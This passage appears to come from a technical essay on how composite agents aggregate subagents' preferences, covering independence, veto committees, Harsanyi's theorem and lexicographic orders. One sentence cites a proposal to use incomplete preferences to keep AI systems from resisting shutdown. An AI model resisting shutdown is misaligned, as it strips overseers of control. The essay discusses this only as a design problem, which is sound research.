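The couple would choose Boston if California were not a possibility. Since it is, they plan to go to Atlanta if the offer does not come, because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases where it does. This violates independence. If the offer does not come and someone lets them pay a penny to switch to Boston, Garrabrant's couple declines, because they care about fairness across everything that might have happened, including the California offer. They are updateless, meaning they carry out the policy that looked best before they learned the outcome. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that dropping independence need not make an agent exploitable,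 and describes research on updateless agents as converging on the same conclusion.

One objection is that Alice and Bob could do better with insurance. If Bob compensated Alice in some other way, they could choose a plan that both prefer to either plan in the table. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximize a sum if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, but he assumes they can't do so efficiently. Another objection is that a fair procedure for settling disputes is not a preference, and that calling it a preference only makes it look irrational. That seems to me mostly a question of words, since a composite agent has to act on some ranking whatever we call it.

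The burden of remembering past options is harder to dismiss. Two couples with the same savings, tastes and current options may have to move to different cities because one couple once had a chance of going to California. Garrabrant extends the reasoning to offers that appear and disappear before the couple has made any plan, in which case they may ask what they would have agreed to. It is unclear how far back this reasoning should go. If Bob narrowly missed a great job ten years before he met Alice, they might have to move to Atlanta by the same argument. Such an agent needs a starting point for its averages, and the utility function doesn't supply one.

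Describing the outcomes in more detail can save independence without violating the Pareto condition only if the subagents themselves want fair procedures. With the extra detail, a (9, 1) that follows a fair toss is a different outcome from a (9, 1) that the composite simply decreed, and it could have a higher utility. But if our composite's subagents care only about their own returns, both are indifferent between the two kinds of (9, 1), so the Pareto condition requires the composite to be indifferent too.

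### A committee with vetoes

Every composite so far could compare any two options. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) models systems that cannot as committees in which every member has a veto, so the committee leaves its current position only if the change makes no member worse off. In his example, a committee is choosing pizza toppings, and one member wants pepperoni while the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping but will never trade one topping for the other. It has no preference between the two, but it is not indifferent either, because an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth for free, and this committee keeps whichever it has.

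Both members of such a committee agree to trade (4, 4) for the coin toss. If the toss ends at (9, 1), subagent 1 vetoes another one, because its expected return would fall from 9 to 5. The committee does not have to remember that subagent 2 already had a chance to win. It never overrides a unanimous preference, and its ranking satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third scales down the differences between their expected returns without changing their signs. But it violates the completeness axiom, which is also one of Harsanyi's premises.

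Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. He was interested in financial markets, which are hard to exploit but in general do not maximize a utility function. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and the traders will not redistribute it just because an outsider would prefer a different distribution. He also suggested that human behaviour may be closer to a committee's than to a single maximizer's. His argument covered only choices without uncertainty, and he left the extension to lotteries open.

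Four years later he withdrew part of it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with the objection that a committee with vetoes passes up gains that all its members want. Their own example has three relevant pizzas:

| | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utility for John | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility for David | 3 | 1 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David does. They could both gain by giving up some vetoes. Suppose that on 20% of evenings they have mushroom and can get anchovy, and that on 40% they have anchovy and can get pepperoni. John agrees to always allow the trade for anchovy, and David agrees to allow the trade for pepperoni with probability one half. They still eat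 anchovy on 40% of evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20% of evenings, and each gains 0.2 in expected utility.

*Why Not Subagents?* generalizes this trick. Whenever the committee prefers B to A but cannot compare either of them with C, a randomized contract can shift some probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. Such contracts remain useful until no set of options like this is left, and a utility function can then represent the remaining preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer. This would be a problem for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, which was one reason they wrote the essay.

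They present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The members behave as if they cared about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The value of a pizza may depend on what they can exchange it for later, so a contract might have to specify a whole policy that responds to new information. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that appeal to both, although they could then bet with each other. Bargaining over the gains can also break down.

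More importantly for our question, the essay's utility function does not determine how the committee should rank lotteries. The essay builds the function by ordering groups of equally good options and numbering them, so it only reproduces choices among definite pizzas. The argument therefore supports completeness but does not address independence, and an SER composite with product welfare could accept all of it.

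The contract resembles Diamond's coin. Two subagents who must choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9) can agree to toss a coin and then build an agent that maximizes only the winner's return. That agent satisfies every axiom and will not toss again. The preference for a fair chance applies only once, when the composite is built. Whether this is better than an SER composite depends on how many decisions follow, because the loser has no influence on any of them, even when a small sacrifice by the winner would help the loser a lot.

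### What the subagents' utilities are

All of this assumed that each subagent wants the highest expected return. Suppose instead that a subagent's utility is the logarithm of its return, so that it dislikes risk. The same choice now looks different:

| | Sure (4, 4) | Coin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected utility for each subagent | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| ESR with summed logarithms | 2.77 | 2.20 |
| SER with the product of average returns | 16 | 25 |

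Both subagents now want (4, 4), and so does the ESR composite with summed logarithms. This is no accident, because

$$\mathbb E[\log R_1+\log R_2]=\mathbb E[\log R_1]+\mathbb E[\log R_2].$$

The composite's score is a weighted sum of the subagents' expected utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and it no longer conflicts with unanimity. The SER composite now overrides a unanimous preference, because it still accepts the coin.

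This fix does not work for every ESR composite. If each subagent cares only about its own return, no choice of subagent utilities turns the expected product of two returns into a weighted sum, because the product cannot be written as a function of the first return plus a function of the second. We saw earlier that the product and the summed logarithms can disagree under ESR. Of the two, only the summed logarithms can belong to a composite that always respects unanimity.

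Whether a composite is linear or nonlinear therefore depends on how we describe its subagents, not only on its behaviour. A sum of logarithms is a nonlinear scalarization of the subagents' returns but a linear scalarization of their logarithmic utilities. The economist John Weymark made a similar point in 1991 about Harsanyi's theorem. As Fleurbaey and Mongin explain it, the expected-utility axioms concern only the order of preference, and an expected utility is just a convenient way to represent that order. If we apply a curved increasing function to each individual's utility numbers, nobody's preferences change, but the social utility is no longer a plain sum of the new numbers. On this view, the linearity of Harsanyi's formula has no significance.

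Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi's claim that his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that social welfare is the sum of individual well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well off people are. Someone may be twice as well off with 9 units as with 4 and still refuse to gamble for the 9. Adding up the utilities then doesn't give total well-being. For Sen, the theorem was a result about how to represent preferences, with little ethical content.

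Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a reply. They start with a traditional utilitarian who ranks only sure outcomes, by the sum $z_1+\dots+z_n$ of individual well-being. They then assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Let $f_i(z_i)$ be the utility that describes individual $i$'s choices between lotteries, and let $f$ do the same for the utilitarian. Harsanyi's theorem gives

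$$f(z_1+\dots+z_n)=f_1(z_1)+\dots+f_n(z_n),$$

if each $f_i$ includes its weight. The left side depends only on the total. Giving one more unit of well-being to anyone must therefore raise the right side by the same amount, however much that person or anyone else already has. With continuous functions and enough variety among the outcomes, this is possible only if every $f_i$ is a straight line with the same slope. The two measures then agree after all, and anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximizes a weighted sum of well-being. The weights need not be equal, however, so this still falls short of traditional utilitarianism.

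The reply assumes that the extension to lotteries exists. Suppose a utilitarian adds up returns and so ranks a sure (9, 1) above a sure (4, 4), by 10 to 8. If the subagents choose between lotteries according to logarithms, Harsanyi's conditions with equal weights give the opposite ranking, because $\log 16$ exceeds $\log 9$. Other weights can put (9, 1) above (4, 4), but they then put (1, 9) below (4, 4), although its sum is also 10. This utilitarian has to give up the sum of returns, the subagents' attitude to risk or one of the conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin have shown that these views are inconsistent, but Sen could still drop one of the conditions.

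Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that the dispute is about the meaning of words. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but terms such as "well-being" did not settle how much better it was on any exact scale. If so, Harsanyi made a vague notion precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading, rather than confusing two quantities. Greaves is tentative about what the older words meant.

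The question is easier for designed agents. A subagent trained on a reward with standard reinforcement learning maximizes its expected return, so its utility is its return, not the logarithm of its return. If the subagents stand for people, the designer has to find out how those people feel about risk before deciding what a linear composite would be.

Changing the description also doesn't permanently remove the original problem. Kim and colleagues treat ESR with summed logarithms as a linear aggregation of transformed returns, and point out that a linear aggregation can neglect a utility that stays low. The concave $G$ in their two-function objective corrects this, and in our terms it gives an SER composite whose subagents have logarithmic utilities. Suppose a coin decides between (16, 2) and (2, 16), and utility is the base-2 logarithm. The outcomes have utilities (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the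 coin has expected utilities (2.5, 2.5). A composite that multiplies the expected utilities scores the coin at 6.25 and each outcome at 4, so it again prefers the coin to both outcomes.

### Absolute priority

The composite can also escape the weighted sum, without overriding a unanimous preference, by following a lexicographic order. This order gives subagent 1 absolute priority and consults subagent 2 only to break exact ties. From best to worst, it ranks our four options as (9, 1), the coin, (4, 4) and (1, 9). It can compare any two lotteries and, like the committee, satisfies the Pareto condition and independence.

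The missing axiom is continuity, which rules out infinite differences in importance. The composite ranks the outcomes (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this order, from best to worst. Continuity therefore requires it to prefer a lottery that gives (0, 1) with a small enough probability and (1, 1) otherwise to a sure (1, 0). But any positive probability of (0, 1) lowers subagent 1's expected return below 1, so the composite prefers the sure (1, 0).

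So no weighted sum represents this preference, and no other function does either. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function representative if it ranks alternatives exactly as the preference does, and he cites Gérard Debreu's proof that none exists for a lexicographic order. For every number $x$ between 0 and 1, an agent that may randomize among the three outcomes can achieve both $(x,\,1-x)$ and $(x,\,1)$. It prefers the second, so a representative $u$ would have to leave a gap between $u(x,\,1-x)$ and $u(x,\,1)$. Gaps for different values of $x$ cannot overlap, since the agent always prefers a larger $x$. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

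Rodriguez-Soto illustrates the problem with weighted sums by mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1), and claims that a weight of 0.9 on the first objective is too low to rank all these mixtures correctly. This is a slip, since any weight above one half ranks them correctly. The problem arises with mixtures that include (1, 1), as it did earlier with the reward $10x+y$.

The composite can be decisive without a utility function. Rodriguez-Soto notes that in any finite problem, some policy is best from every state under a lexicographic order. The forced first step in the chain problem cannot change which option is ahead under this order, because it adds the same rewards to both. Rodriguez-Soto's definition of preferences also includes incomplete ones, such as the committee's. A policy is then "maximal" if no other policy is strictly better. Our committee has a range of maximal options, including (9, 1), (1,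 9) and the coin, and its preference alone does not determine which one to choose.

Lexicographic orders are popular when one objective is safety, because no gain in performance can then make up for a loss of safety. However, they leave subagent 2 with almost no influence. A composite that estimates expected returns from data will hardly ever find an exact tie on the first objective, so it will give up any amount of the second for an apparent gain of 0.001 in the first.

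Counting small differences as ties, the obvious remedy, can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the composite ignores differences of up to 0.1 in the first objective. It prefers (0.92, 1) to (1, 0), and (0.84, 2) to (0.92, 1), because each pair ties on the first objective and the second objective decides. But it also prefers (1, 0) to (0.84, 2), because they differ by 0.16 on the first objective. Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange and repeat the cycle as often as they liked.

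Rodriguez-Soto instead applies the tolerance to value vectors. He calls a utility function near-representative if every policy that maximizes it has a value vector within a small distance of that of a policy the preference ranks highest. He cites recent work that uses deep reinforcement learning to look for near-representative weighted sums in problems too large for exact methods. A weighted sum cannot produce cyclic preferences, and with enough weight on safety, its best policy can be the same as the lexicographic order's. In our first example, any weight above one half on subagent 1 selects (9, 1).
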